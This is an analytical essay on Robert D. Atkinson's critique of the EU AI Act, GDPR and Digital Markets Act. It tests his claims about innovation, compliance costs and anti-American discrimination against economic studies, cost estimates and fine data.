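# Robert D. Atkinson's critique of the EU AI Act and European digital regulation

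## Atkinson, the European laws he criticises, and his objection to precaution

Robert D. Atkinson is a technology-policy analyst in Washington and the founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that studies how government policy affects innovation. Since at least 2016 he has argued that European technology law slows innovation, and that the United States should neither copy it nor tolerate its effects on American companies. He mainly criticises the European Union's privacy law, its law on large online platforms and its AI Act. He makes the same general objection to all three, arguing that European lawmakers ask inventors to prove that a new technology is safe instead of helping it spread.

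Atkinson holds a doctorate in city and regional planning. Before ITIF, he worked at Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, ran an economic policy council in Rhode Island and was vice president of the Progressive Policy Institute, another Washington think tank. According to his biography on ITIF's site, he founded the institute in 2006, led it for twenty years and is now a senior fellow there. Daniel Castro succeeded him as president on 4 May 2026. Every administration from Clinton's to Biden's gave Atkinson an advisory post, and he has testified to Congress more than 30 times.

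His books include *Innovation Economics* (2012), on the race between countries for technological advantage, and *Big Is Beautiful* (2018), a defence of large companies. He is not a libertarian, and in the autumn of 2026 he was publishing a series, "Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War", that urges Washington to build up strategic industries against China. His disagreement with Brussels is therefore more about what government does than about how much of it there is. His most relevant book on this subject is *Technology Fears and Scapegoats* (2024), written with David Moschella, a fellow at the institute. It disputes 40 common charges against technology companies, AI and data collection, and concludes, in ITIF's description, that technology's effect on society is overwhelmingly positive. Atkinson said in an interview with Shane Tews, *Busting Tech Myths* (2024), that "the people who really need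 to read this book are the Europeans."

### Who pays for ITIF

ITIF, a nonprofit, publishes the names of donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. The list, *Our Supporters*, has about sixty entries and does not give amounts. Most of the donors are companies and trade associations, but there are also a few foundations and one anonymous donor. The list includes Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, which are the five American companies subject to special duties under Europe's platform law. It also includes the AI developer Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia.

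A report by Benjamin Mueller for ITIF's Center for Data Innovation estimated that the AI Act, then a proposal, would cost €31 billion over five years. In July 2021, soon after publication, *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with ‘warnings’* (2021), an article on the technology news site The Next Web, called the report's arithmetic "fuzzy" and "cherry-picked", and pointed out that ITIF's board included government-affairs and policy staff from Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and Google. Atkinson did not write the report, but he repeated its figures two months later in *Advancing U.S. Goals in the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2021), which advised American negotiators.

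The article named the interests but did not show which of Mueller's assumptions was wrong. Company funding is a good reason to check ITIF's numbers and to ask which questions the institute does not address, but it cannot make an argument or an estimate of compliance costs wrong. A reader who dismissed every interested party would also have to dismiss the European Commission, which proposed the AI Act and now helps to enforce it.

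### The three laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, limits what organisations may do with personal data. Article 5 of the law, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), requires them to process it lawfully, fairly and transparently. Two further limits, quoted in *Data Protection for Organisations* by Malta's regulator, the IDPC, bear more directly on AI. "Purpose limitation" requires organisations to collect data for a specified purpose and not use it in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. "Data minimisation" lets them process only the data that the purpose requires. AI developers often want to train systems on data gathered for another purpose, and Atkinson objects to purpose limitation on that ground. The law also gives people rights over data about themselves and sets up independent supervisory authorities to enforce it.

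The Digital Markets Act (DMA), formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2022), addresses market power by placing duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control a core platform service. The European Parliament's *Digital Markets Act* summary includes search engines, app stores, social networks and operating systems among these services. The usual test for a gatekeeper is a European turnover of at least €7.5 billion a year or a market value of €75 billion, together with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. *Guarding the Gates*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, lists seven gatekeepers, namely the five American companies above, the Chinese firm ByteDance and the Dutch firm Booking. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of rivals, stop people from removing pre-installed apps,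 or track them across other services for advertising without consent. It must let businesses see the data they generate on its platform and let them tell their customers about offers elsewhere. These rules are ex ante, meaning that they bind the company before anyone has shown that a particular practice did harm, whereas an ordinary antitrust case comes afterwards.

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a risk-based regulation, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk.

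- At the top, the Act bans nine practices, among them social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases.
- High-risk systems come next, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Their providers must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, cybersecurity and monitoring, and must complete a conformity assessment before sale. This is a check against the Act's requirements, and often the provider carries it out itself.
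- Some systems carry only transparency duties. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, for example, or looking at a deepfake.
- Everything else, which is most AI, faces almost no new duties.

Providers of general-purpose AI models, on which other firms build products, have separate duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control over the AI. Fines reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches, according to the law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024). The Commission can also demand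 access to a general-purpose model and order its provider to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

In December 2026 the bans, the transparency duties and the duties for general-purpose models apply. A July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties, which do not yet apply. The dates below follow that amendment and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

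| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Eight of the nine bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 (enforcement from 2 August 2026) |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output, for generators on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
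| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The conformity assessment, which Atkinson singled out for criticism in 2021, is therefore not yet mandatory for anyone. Any costs to companies so far have come from preparing for it and changing their plans.

### Precaution and innovation

Atkinson attributes the faults he sees in European digital law to the precautionary principle. According to ITIF's summary of his 2020 article for *Latin Trade*, the principle holds that if an innovation may cause harm, the people proposing it must prove that it will not. He would replace it with an "innovation principle", which holds that new technologies usually benefit society and carry modest risks, so government should facilitate them and ensure baseline protections where harms make them necessary.

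The two principles differ on what should happen while nobody yet knows whether a technology is safe. Suppose a company has built a new tool for screening job applicants. Under the precautionary principle, the tool stays off the market until its maker has shown that it is harmless. Under the innovation principle, employers may start using it, and the government needs a reason to step in. Precaution sometimes keeps out tools that would have done good, a loss few people notice because the products never went on sale. When the innovation principle lets in a harmful tool, particular job applicants are hurt before there is a rule to protect them.

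Atkinson thinks delay is the much worse error. He told Tews that technological change was "incredibly slow" and that American labour productivity had grown over the previous 15 years or so at the slowest rate in the country's history. If rising incomes depend on innovation, a rule that holds innovation back makes nearly everyone a little poorer every year. ITIF, the institute he founded, states as a principle that policy should "almost always err on the side of spurring innovation".

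The fact that new technologies have usually turned out well supports a general presumption in their favour, but a regulator can't infer from it whether AI credit scoring, say, is an exception. Atkinson's principle allows protections where they are necessary, which leaves open which protections are necessary and how anyone would find out. The European Commission has a reason not to wait for evidence of harm, because it is often impossible to discover why an AI system made a decision. A rejected applicant may therefore be unable to tell whether the system treated them unfairly, and regulators who wait for such harm to become apparent may never intervene.

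The AI Act also does not fit his definition of precaution very well. Developers of most AI systems do not have to prove anything. The Act goes further than precaution for the banned practices, which as a rule would remain unlawful even if they were proven safe. The high-risk duties come closest, because the provider has to prove something before sale. But the provider only has to show that the system meets a list of requirements, which is much easier than showing that it will do no harm.

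### Whose values?

Supporters of European regulation often say that it rests on values, implying that the American approach rests on commerce. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, had called the European system "values based". Atkinson responded in his 2021 paper that Americans and Europeans share a belief in democracy, human rights and the rule of law, but that the American system is also built on "the values of innovation, progress, and growth". In his view, the European system is built on stability and the protection of incumbent interests. He saw the two sides disagreeing about "creative destruction" (new products and firms replacing old ones), large companies, how far to trust regulators, and how to weigh growth against fairness and social protection.

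Atkinson is right about the American half of his comparison. Wanting people to have higher incomes is a moral aim, and its defenders need not accept that their opponents' aims are morally superior. He is less careful about the European half. He lists fairness and social protection among the things Europeans weigh against growth, but when he sums up the European system, he replaces them with the interests of incumbents. That description also fits poorly with the DMA, which imposes duties on the strongest incumbents in digital markets. Atkinson explains this by saying that Brussels wants to hobble American giants so that European firms can grow, but that is an accusation of protectionism and needs its own evidence.

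Atkinson's arguments about Europe's goals and about its means of pursuing them are also in tension. If Europeans care more about fairness and less about growth, they may knowingly accept slower innovation, and an American can reject that tradeoff without being entitled to call it a mistake. Atkinson does call it a mistake, so he needs his other claim, that European policymakers accept very high regulatory costs for goals that different policies could reach at lower cost. This second argument is better, and evidence can settle it.

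He does want some rules. In the paper's comparison of the digital economy to a car, government should tune the engine and supply the fuel, "as well as sensible guardrails". He wants Congress to pass a national privacy law, though not one based on the GDPR. It would give consumers reasonable rights, override state and local privacy laws and stop individuals from suing companies under it. He wants antitrust authorities to keep prosecuting anticompetitive behaviour, judged by its harm to consumers. He also supports international tax reform to limit tax havens, and accepts that American companies operating in Europe must follow European rules, much as American cars sold there must meet European standards.

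Atkinson agrees with European policymakers that companies should not use AI systems with significant biases that harm consumers. He says many policies could serve that goal and that they differ widely in how much they hinder innovation, but he does not say which he would choose. His examples of European proposals that hurt innovation and American firms include conformity assessment before sale, and testing on data that might put companies from outside the EU at a disadvantage. Without assessment before sale, a regulator would need some other way to find a biased hiring tool, probably after employers had begun to use it, and he does not suggest one in the paper.

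## His claim that the GDPR and the AI Act slow innovation

Atkinson argues that European rules restrict companies' use of data and add compliance costs, so companies build and adopt less new technology and Europe falls behind. In his 2021 paper he wrote that Europe had failed to produce world-leading digital firms, and had lost global market share, "in no small part" because of its precautionary approach. Each step of this argument needs its own evidence, because a rule can cost companies a lot without changing what they invent, and a real loss of innovation may still be too small to explain why Europe has no company like Google.

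On 14 April 2016, the day the European Parliament approved the GDPR, Atkinson predicted in an ITIF statement that history would probably judge the law a mistake. He said its provisions would be "like trying to sail with an anchor overboard" and that businesses, civil society groups and governments would find it unduly hard to use data to start ventures, expand existing ones or solve problems in health care and education. He gave no figures and no date for judging these predictions, but researchers have since looked for several of the effects.

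### What the GDPR requires of AI developers

In 2021 Atkinson wrote that the GDPR's right to explanation could reduce the accuracy of AI, its right to erasure would harm AI systems, and its prohibition on repurposing data would limit innovation. He did not explain these claims, but cited *The Impact of the EU’s New Data Protection Regulation on AI* (2018), an ITIF report by his colleagues Nick Wallace and Daniel Castro. The report warned that without amendment the law would "all but consign Europe to second-tier status" in AI.

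Atkinson is about right that requiring explanations could make AI less accurate, because the best models are often the hardest to explain. A bank could score loan applicants with a short list of weighted factors, or with a neural network that predicts defaults better but that nobody can explain. If the law requires an explanation, the bank may choose the worse model. But the GDPR's requirement is fairly narrow. Article 22 covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, and Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an Austrian credit check, that the company must explain in understandable terms how it used the person's data, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough. A lender therefore has some reason to avoid a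 model it can't explain, while a film-recommendation service generally does not.

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can have their data deleted in certain circumstances, for example when they withdraw the consent on which a company relied. Deleting one record from a training set of millions makes almost no difference. Deletion is harder after training, because a trained model has no row of data to delete. If the right extends to the model itself, the developer may have to retrain it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that whether a model contains personal data depends on the model. So erasure is a risk for some developers, but Atkinson does not estimate how large it is.

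Purpose limitation, which restricts the reuse of data, matters most. It applies, for example, when a hospital that collected scans to treat patients wants to train a diagnostic model on them. The law presumes that scientific research is compatible with the original purpose, though health data needs a further legal justification, so the rule is less absolute than Atkinson's wording suggests. Practice is often stricter than the text. *Innovation and the GDPR*, a review by Nicholas Martin and Max von Grafenstein published in February 2026, cites a Nordic medical consortium that "spent more time ensuring GDPR compliance than on actual research activities". Martin and von Grafenstein disagree about the remedy. Martin, an innovation researcher at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute, would loosen the reuse rules themselves. Von Grafenstein, a legal scholar, finds the text surprisingly open to innovation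 and blames legal uncertainty and timid compliance departments. If he is right, clearer guidance would remove much of the harm without changing the law's principles.

### What happened after 2018

Most studies of the GDPR compare how Europe changed after May 2018 with how another place, usually the United States, changed over the same period, and attribute the difference to the law. This method works only if nothing else affected only one of the two places.

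Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman applied it to venture capital in 2021. Their main result, according to an essay on the site Silicon Continent by a former member of the European Parliament, was that the number of monthly deals in the EU fell 26.1 percent relative to the United States. For data-intensive companies the fall was about 31 percent. European venture investment still grew until 2021, according to Martin and von Grafenstein, so the law seems to have slowed its growth, mainly because American investors pulled back. The fall in deals is the best evidence for Atkinson's prediction about new ventures, particularly since companies that relied on data lost more.

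The evidence for two other well-known results is much weaker. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and that the entry of new apps fell by half. But Google was removing low-quality apps and changing its review process in the same period, Apple's store had no comparable loss of apps, and Europe accounted for less than 18 percent of the Google store's app revenue.

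Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024) studied customers of a global cloud-computing provider. Two years after the GDPR, European firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing than American firms, relative to earlier trends. Demirer's team inferred that the law had raised the cost of data by 20 percent. Martin and von Grafenstein reject that inference because the GDPR regulates both storing personal data and computing on it, so firms have no reason to cut storage more than computing. The steepest fall in storage, 40 percent, was among manufacturers, which are unlikely to handle more personal data than software companies. American investment in AI also more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, which could have produced the same gap without any privacy law.

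In a 2019 survey by the German economic research institute ZEW, 35 percent of firms said the GDPR had complicated innovation, 40 percent reported no effect and fewer than 5 percent said it had helped. Economists who analysed the ZEW data found no fall in total innovation up to 2020, but they did find a small shift from products new to the market, whose sales fell 0.9 percent, to products new only to the firm, whose sales rose 1.8 percent. The German trade association Bitkom reports far more damage. In each of its surveys since 2020, between 56 and 100 percent of companies said the law had ended or prevented an innovation project in the previous year, up from 14 percent in 2019. A result of 100 percent probably reflects general irritation as well as lost projects, but the rise is hard to dismiss.

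The GDPR's measured effects on AI are small. One study found that AI patenting by EU firms fell 1.1 percent after 2018. But another found that among 11 large American financial companies, those with more European business later invested more in AI, perhaps because the GDPR had forced them to organize their data. Few smaller European firms have the money to do the same. Small firms have also lost share of the market for web-tracking technology, where concentration rose 17 percent and Google and Facebook gained most.

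Martin and von Grafenstein had expected to find modest effects at most. They concluded instead that the GDPR is having a significant negative effect on innovation overall, though they noted that the measured effects are mostly small and come from about 2018 to 2021. Atkinson therefore got the direction right in 2016, but his phrase "two giant steps backward" implies a much larger effect than anyone has measured. Whether the law was a mistake also depends on how much its privacy protections are worth.

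Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in the London School of Economics discussion paper *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, reject the usual view that EU regulation slows innovation. They analyzed 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office and found no absolute fall in EU patenting after the GDPR or the AI Act proposal. After the GDPR, EU patents in computer security and cryptography grew 22.6 percent, while American ones grew 47.4 percent. When they counted only patents with applicants or inventors from several countries, which they treated as a sign of quality, EU patents grew 71 percent and American ones 44 percent.

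These results don't refute Atkinson. Companies need security and cryptography to comply with the GDPR, so growth in those fields is weak evidence about products that companies dropped because they could not get the data. For the AI Act, the paper compares 2016–2020 with 2021 alone, when the law was only a proposal. A country's patent filings can also rise every year and still be lower than they would have been without a law.

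### The $36 billion estimate

Atkinson's $36 billion figure is Mueller's cost estimate of €31 billion, converted to dollars. The estimate comes from ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) and covers the April 2021 proposal, not the law that the EU adopted in 2024. Mueller put the maximum cost for a small firm at €400,000 in the study's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. Atkinson gave this amount as $470,000.

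Mueller took his main inputs from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) wrote for the Commission. They considered a hypothetical AI product that cost €170,000 to develop. They estimated how long staff would need to meet each of five requirements (on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness), then added the cost of outside purchases and extra staff. The total was €29,277, or about 17 percent of the development cost.

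CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had led that work, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had apparently applied the 17 percent to all AI investment, although the main requirements covered only high-risk systems, which the study put at 10 percent of the total. He had also made no deduction for work that companies do anyway, such as checking that a product is accurate. The study had deducted about 36 percent for this and for learning over time.

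The arithmetic supports CEPS. Both estimates imply European AI investment of roughly €65 billion in 2025. Seventeen percent of that is about €11 billion, close to Mueller's figure for the year. Applying the cost to only a tenth of the investment and then subtracting 36 percent leaves about €0.7 billion, close to the study's figure for compliance. Conformity assessments add roughly the same amount.

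| | Mueller | Renda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI investment that bears the cost | All | 10 percent |
| Deduction for existing practice and learning | None | About 36 percent |
| Cost to the EU in 2025 | €10.9 billion | €1.45 billion |
| Total, 2021–2025 | €31 billion | About €4.4 billion (sum of the yearly figures) |

Mueller told the news site Tech Monitor that the 10 percent was arbitrary, and that sectors covered by the high-risk label made up as much as 35 percent of the European economy. CEPS accepted that researchers could dispute the 10 percent. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, disputed it in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*. But the proposal classified particular uses as high-risk, not whole sectors. In education, for instance, it covered systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, but not school timetabling software.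 Even if 35 percent of AI investment were high-risk, Mueller's method would give about €3.8 billion for 2025, or roughly €6 billion with conformity assessments scaled up to match.

Mueller had a better answer on existing practice, which was that the law is less necessary if companies already do what it requires. The Commission replied that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' good will. Such a law can cost careful companies little and still change how careless ones behave, but its defenders can't also claim that it will greatly improve the average product.

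The estimated fall of almost 20 percent in AI investment depends on the same disputed costs, because Mueller attributed it to their deterrent effect. If the costs applied to only a tenth of AI investment and reduced that tenth by 20 percent, total investment would fall by about 2 percent.

The €400,000 figure for small firms has a firmer basis than CEPS allowed. CEPS said that Mueller had probably added two separate numbers, €330,000 to set up a quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. But the study gives the sum, €401,450, as the maximum first-year cost for a firm with 100 employees, no existing system and one product. For a firm of 50, the range is €216,000 to €319,000. Mueller said that €400,000 would take about 40 percent of the profits of a business with a turnover of €10 million, which implies profits of €1 million. In later years, maintenance would take about 7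 percent. Atkinson was less accurate when he wrote of a "typical" small firm that "deploys" a high-risk system, because the quality-management duty falls on the firm that provides the system. A small employer that bought a hiring tool would not have to pay for a quality management system.

Renda's team probably missed some costs too. They did not count outside legal advice or estimate the cost of delayed market entry, though a six-month wait could matter more than the paperwork to a start-up with a year's cash. Some companies also told them they might avoid regulated AI altogether. On the other hand, the team assumed that an outside body would examine every high-risk system, whereas many providers may check their own.

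Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021), in *More Than Meets The AI*, complained that the draft AI Act's definition of AI would cover a broad range of ordinary software. Legislators later narrowed the definition and exempted some systems that fall under listed uses but pose no significant risk, but they also added duties for general-purpose models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), written shortly before the final text, estimated that those duties would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the investment needed to build such a model. It assumed five people working full-time for three months at San Francisco salaries.

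There are few newer totals. A figure matching Mueller's appeared in March 2026 in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of the industry group DIGITALEUROPE. ITIF's recent post on the subject, *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), gives no new total. The high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027, so any figure for their cost is still a forecast.

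### Why Europe lags

The most prominent European who agrees with Atkinson on this point is Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, who wrote a 2024 report on European competitiveness for the Commission. In a passage quoted on Silicon Continent, Draghi concluded that limits on storing and processing data "create high compliance costs" and hinder creating large data sets for training AI. He also counted around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the EU. His diagnosis is broader than Atkinson's, however, and includes Europe's divided markets and its shortage of capital for growing companies.

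Anu Bradford, the Columbia law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect", argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that other causes explain Europe's technology lag better than digital regulation does. European start-ups have less venture capital than American ones. To expand across Europe, they must deal with more than two dozen legal systems and many languages, while an American company starts with one huge market. Harsh bankruptcy laws make failure harder on founders, and Europe attracts fewer of the skilled immigrants who have started many American technology companies.

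Tomić and Dragičević used data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to estimate how much various factors contribute to the gap between European and American spending on research and development. Fragmented capital markets explained 51 percent of the gap, the mix of industries 48 percent, public research spending 34 percent and regulation about 2 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because they overlap. But they measured regulation with a general index of product-market rules, which is a poor proxy for data protection or AI law, so the 2 percent is not an estimate of the GDPR's effect on that spending.

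Bradford's causes and Atkinson's are also harder to separate than either writer suggests. The venture-capital study found that a privacy law made American investors more reluctant to fund European companies, so regulation may be part of the reason capital is short. The GDPR also leaves member states to set their own rules in 15 areas, which adds to fragmentation.

Timing is a problem for Atkinson's account, particularly of the AI Act. Draghi's report found that 70 percent of foundation models (general-purpose AI models) had come from the United States since 2017, but the Act's first bans applied only in February 2025. The gap in research spending was already 0.82 percent of GDP in 2005 and widened gradually to 1.40 percent by 2023, without speeding up when any of the laws arrived. Atkinson could reply that the precautionary approach is older than these laws, since European data protection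 rules go back to a 1995 directive, and that investors may respond to a proposal years before it applies. Both points are fair, but they would make the AI Act an addition to an older problem, and he would still need evidence that the earlier rules slowed innovation.

Atkinson's own work complicates the last step of his argument, that Europe loses ground. His 2024 ITIF report *Go to the Mattresses* compares how far regions specialise in ten advanced industries. It divides the industries' share of a region's economy by their share of the world economy, so a score of 1 is the global average. In 2020 the EU scored 0.98 and the United States 0.87, and the EU had been ahead fairly steadily since 1998. Atkinson concluded that the United States had fallen behind in these strategically important sectors.

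The index is not evidence that Europe is good at digital innovation, because it counts cars, chemicals, machinery and metals alongside computers and information services, and strength in the first group can hide weakness in the second. A region's score can also fall simply because its other industries, such as finance or health care, grow faster. Atkinson can therefore consistently hold that Europe trails in software and AI while doing well in manufacturing. It is harder for him to blame precaution for a general decline in advanced industry, since Europe regulates chemicals under an expressly precautionary law and his report lists chemicals among the goods in which the EU runs a significant trade surplus with the United States.

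## Why he says the United States should neither copy nor accept European rules

Atkinson wants the United States not to copy European digital laws, and to retaliate where they single out American companies. His advice against copying them rests largely on his claim that they slow innovation. His advice to retaliate needs separate evidence of discrimination, because a law can slow innovation and still treat companies from every country alike.

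### Different rules on each side of the Atlantic

In June 2021 the Biden administration and the EU set up the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for settling disputes over technology. Atkinson worried that Biden's officials, eager to repair relations after Donald Trump's first term, would concede too much. In his paper that September, he asked the American officials to agree on four questions before negotiating.

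- Should technology policy mainly address social concerns or speed up growth? He chose growth, and thought governments could handle most of the social concerns at home.
- How much should the United States give up for better relations? He accepted some compromise, but not on key economic interests.
- Should the two sides write common rules? Not if that meant adopting Europe's.
- How hard should Washington press Europe to oppose Chinese trade practices and digital authoritarianism? He wanted concrete joint action, but would have counted even limited European help as a success.

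Common rules save a company from building two versions of a product, and Atkinson accepted that they are generally better than separate ones. He objected that everyone who favours harmonisation expects their own rules to prevail. He openly said he would have supported global standards if they were American.

He also thought harmonisation was unnecessary, since American AI sold in Europe can follow European rules just as American cars do. World Trade Organization rules let countries block digital imports that break local law, unless the restriction is hidden protectionism. Some differences reflect values that negotiators are unlikely to change, such as Germany's ban on Holocaust denial, which has no equivalent in the United States.

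The comparison with cars works well for a hiring tool that its maker can adapt for each market, but less well for a large AI model, which a developer trains once at great expense and sells everywhere. That developer may follow the strictest market's rules worldwide, so Europe could shape American products without any agreement. Atkinson thought rules with cross-border effects did require compromise, and he included competition policy, data transfers and business taxes, but not privacy or AI regulation.

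He wanted Congress to pass the national privacy law described earlier, partly as a concession. He wrote that if Americans expected Europe to compromise, it was reasonable for them to compromise too. He did not propose an American version of the AI Act.

### Is the Digital Markets Act aimed at Americans?

Atkinson had already accused the EU of "soft digital protectionism" in ITIF's *EU Hypocrisy on Digital Trade* (2020). He wrote that European politicians complained about American dominance even though the EU had a $130.4 billion trade surplus with the United States in 2019. The American surplus in cloud computing, information services and telecommunications was only $1.8 billion.

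These figures leave out much of what American technology companies earn in Europe, because sales by their Irish subsidiaries don't count as American exports. Atkinson himself later said that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 69 percent of the EU cloud market in 2021. In any case, a trade balance can't show discrimination, since Germany's large car exports, for example, don't show whether a rule for app stores is fair.

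He was more direct in *Protecting American Innovation by Establishing and Enforcing Strong Digital Trade Rules*, his September 2024 testimony to a House trade subcommittee, where he said the DMA should have been called the "U.S. Tech Firms Act". He repeated the line a month later in *Go to the Mattresses*, his report for ITIF.

His main evidence is remarks made in 2021 by Andreas Schwab, the German member who steered the bill through the European Parliament. Schwab suggested the law should target only the five biggest American companies and "maybe six with [China]'s Alibaba". He did not want to add a seventh "to include a European gatekeeper to please Biden".

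The remarks are awkward for the EU because Schwab plainly knew which companies the law would hit. But he gave a reason based on market power, calling the targets "the biggest bottlenecks", and he refused to treat diplomacy as a reason to add a European company. He also wanted a narrower law than the one that passed. He proposed thresholds of €10 billion in turnover and €100 billion in market value, and the final ones are a quarter lower.

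Atkinson went further in ITIF's *Defending American Tech in Global Markets* (2025), written with Hilal Aka, then a policy analyst there. They called the DMA a "non-tariff attack", their term for a foreign tax, fine or rule that looks like ordinary regulation but targets leading American companies. They claimed lawmakers had "reverse-engineered" its thresholds to catch Apple, Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

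Those companies are five of the seven gatekeepers, none of which has a European parent. The other two are ByteDance and Booking. Booking.com operates from Amsterdam but belongs to an American company, Booking Holdings, which limits how far it supports the EU's defence.

This doesn't prove discrimination either, since few European platforms are large enough to qualify. A European platform that met the thresholds but escaped the duties would be much better evidence, and Atkinson's testimony does not name one. He could argue instead that lawmakers were wrong to write strict advance rules for search engines and app stores, where Americans lead, and not for industries where European companies are powerful. But some of the businesses that gain from the DMA are American too. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, has fought Apple and Google over app-store rules in both the United States and Europe.

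The European Commission replies that its rules apply to every company operating in the EU, wherever it comes from, and that it punishes conduct. In its most recent large case, it fined Google €890 million in July 2026. *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, an article by 冯 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, summarised the Commission's reasons. Google had displayed its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services more prominently than rivals' in search results, and had restricted app developers from telling users about cheaper offers outside its app store. The Commission gave Google 60 days to change both practices.

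American courts have objected to similar conduct. In 2024 a federal judge in California ordered Google to let developers tell users about offers outside its store, after a jury found the company held an illegal monopoly. Atkinson and Aka complain that foreign governments use American antitrust cases to justify their own measures. But those cases are also evidence that a regulator can object to Google's behaviour without being biased against Americans.

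### What the fines show

The European Commission fined Google about $9 billion in three competition cases decided between 2017 and 2019. Atkinson told Congress that the Commission sometimes seemed to be trying to fund itself through such fines. He pointed out that the US Federal Trade Commission had found no "search bias" when it examined Google's results. In a report with Aka, he put EU fines on American technology companies at $6.7 billion in 2024 alone, equal to nearly 20 percent of the EU's tariff revenue.

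According to the ITIF report, American companies accounted for €4.68 billion of the €5.65 billion in GDPR fines by April 2025, or 83 percent. Yet they supplied only 10 percent of the EU's imports of information and communications services.

Import share is the wrong benchmark because it misses much of American companies' business in Europe. Europeans who use Facebook, for example, deal with Meta's Irish subsidiary, so much of Meta's European business does not appear as an import from the United States. A better benchmark would be American companies' share of the personal data that businesses handle in Europe, and their share of serious violations. Nobody has a good measure of either, but the 69 percent share of the cloud market suggests that the American share could be far above 10 percent. The maximum fine also rises with a company's worldwide turnover, so a very large company can pay more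 for the same offence.

A company's share of penalties depends as much on its violations as on its market share. German carmakers have paid most of the American penalties for cheating on diesel emissions tests, mainly because of what Volkswagen did, but that doesn't show that American emissions law discriminates against Germans.

Atkinson has a stronger point about data transfers. In 2023 Meta received a $1.3 billion fine for sending Europeans' data to the United States under standard contract terms, which he said thousands of American companies also used. European courts had objected that American intelligence agencies could access such data. Atkinson asked why regulators had not cut off transfers to China, where the state's powers of surveillance are greater. This was a fair challenge in 2024, but in May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly over transfers to China.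 Adding that fine to the April total lowers the American share from 83 to about 76 percent.

He said that GDPR fines of $3.1 billion on American companies between 2020 and 2023 were equivalent to $29 per American household. The United States has about 131 million households, so the figure is nearer $24, or $6 a year. The cost also fell first on the companies' shareholders, many of whom are not American.

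The report with Aka also cites a much larger figure, a possible $2.2 trillion in lost revenue for the five biggest American technology companies by 2030. The figure comes from a study by the CCIA, a technology trade association, and LAMA Economic Research. The study estimated that EU rules cost the companies $33 billion in 2024, about a tenth of the revenue concerned. It then treated this loss as a cut in annual growth from 28 to 15.5 percent and repeated the cut every year. If the rules instead reduced revenue by the same share each year, the seven-year total would be about $370 billion.

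### Standards and digital sovereignty

Atkinson criticizes the AI Act mainly over technical standards. Standards bodies write detailed methods for meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If suitable European standards don't exist, the Commission can issue its own "common specifications." Atkinson warned that officials could use these to bypass international standards behind closed doors and give European companies an advantage. He thought the Commission could create an excuse to issue them by setting a deadline that the standards bodies were bound to miss.

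He was right that the deadline was unrealistic. The standards ran late, which was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026. But he overstated the Commission's power when he wrote that companies would have to follow common specifications to sell in Europe. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a provider may use another method if it can show that the result is at least equivalent. The Act's preamble also calls the specifications an exceptional fallback. A small company might still follow them to avoid proving equivalence, so they could favour European methods in practice. That would be a reason to watch how the Commission writes them, but it isn't evidence that it has discriminated.

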